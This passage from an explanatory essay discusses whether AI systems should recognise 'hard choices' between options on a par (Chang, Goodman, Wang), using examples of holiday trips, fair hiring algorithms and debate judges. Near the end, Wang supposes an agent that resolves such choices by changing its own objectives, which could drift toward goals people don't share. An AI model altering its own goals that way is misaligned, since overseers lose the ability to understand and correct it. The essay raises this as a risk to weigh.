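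That may be reasonable when someone must choose quickly, though how much better each trip would be also matters. But the choice then depends on a small and perhaps badly estimated difference in probability, and this approach assumes that the traveller has no reasons of her own once the trips are on a par. In any case, the judge should not report the result as "Bali is better".

### Should people make the hard choices?

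Chang wants AI systems to recognise hard choices and hand them to people. In the interview with Cherwell, Chang compares current systems to ones built without the idea of equality, which would have to call one of two equally good options better. Developers would obviously fix such a system, and Chang thinks they should do the same for parity. People could then commit to one option. In a debate, the judge would return the decision to the traveller as an open choice, along with the best arguments for each trip.

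Chang concedes that this will be expensive. If a service handled 100,000 comparisons a day and judges reported parity in 2 per cent of them, people would need about 167 hours a day to spend five minutes on each reported case. False reports of parity would add to that time. A model trained to predict people's verdicts could save some of it, but if the model gives each option a single score, it will hide the cases Chang wants people to see.

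Some choices also can't wait. A self-driving car chooses a path at every moment, and Wang points out that handing each hard choice to the driver would defeat the purpose of the car and could be dangerous. The traveller choosing a holiday, by contrast, can easily spare five minutes, and the choice is hers. Wang adds that people have long let ordinary software decide things for them without requiring it to recognise hard choices. That doesn't show they were right to, but Chang needs to explain what has changed. One answer is that AI systems now make a much wider range of choices with less supervision.

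### Goodman's hard limit

Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, draws a stricter conclusion from Chang's theory, that AI cannot and should not resolve hard choices. Machine learning needs an objective function, which reduces everything good and bad about a result to one number. If two options are on a par, no such number represents how they compare. An AI system also cannot learn the right number by watching people, because someone who picks pie over sorbet may still think the two are on a par.

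Goodman's main example is a hiring algorithm that should treat men and women fairly. Researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of fairness. One condition is that a given score should mean the same for women and men, and two others concern each sex's average scores. In general, no algorithm can meet all three. Goodman concludes that some definitions of fairness are on a par and that only people can commit to one.

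The conclusion doesn't follow from the conflict alone, because two conditions can be impossible to meet together even though one matters more for a particular job. Goodman would need something like the small-improvement test to show that neither matters more. The argument about objective functions only rules out choosing between the Alaska and Bali trips by giving each a score. Developers can still reward a debater with a single number for correctly answering "neither is better", since this doesn't require putting the trips on a single scale.

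Goodman also says that there is no obvious way to know in advance when hard choices will arise, and that they can be as small as choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Ethiopia. If so, a ban on letting AI resolve hard choices is difficult to apply without a system that can detect them. The ban also seems too strict for small choices, since a traveller who tells an AI assistant to pick one of the two trips and book it has done little, if anything, wrong.

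### Could an AI agent resolve them itself?

Wang separates recognising a hard choice from resolving it, and thinks current AI agents can do neither. To resolve one, in Wang's sense, an agent must deliberate until it prefers an option, rather than just pick one. People do this by reconsidering what they want. Some AI systems can adjust their own goals, but only within limits their designers set.

Wang doubts that language models face choices of their own when they give advice, because the traveller, not the model, wants good weather. This doubt matters less for a debate judge, which only has to report correctly how the trips compare. Wang accepts that developers could in theory train a model to recognise the choices people find hard, but doubts that they could collect the data, since few people can tell incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty. The small-improvement test eases this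 problem because people only have to answer simple questions about pairs of trips, but it doesn't solve it, because people who are merely unsure may give the same answers.

Wang considers three responses to a choice the agent has recognised as hard: asking a person, picking at random, and letting the agent resolve it. Picking at random is quick and easy, and Wang, unlike Chang, sees nothing wrong with it when the choice is between Lisbon and Barcelona. It is harder to accept for Sartre's young man, who must choose between going to war and staying with his mother. An agent that could resolve such choices might help when nobody has time to step in. But it would have to change its own objectives, which could make it harder to understand and lead it towards goals people don't share. Wang leaves open whether the benefit is worth that risk, and whether people should keep some choices for themselves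 even if AI agents become able to make them.
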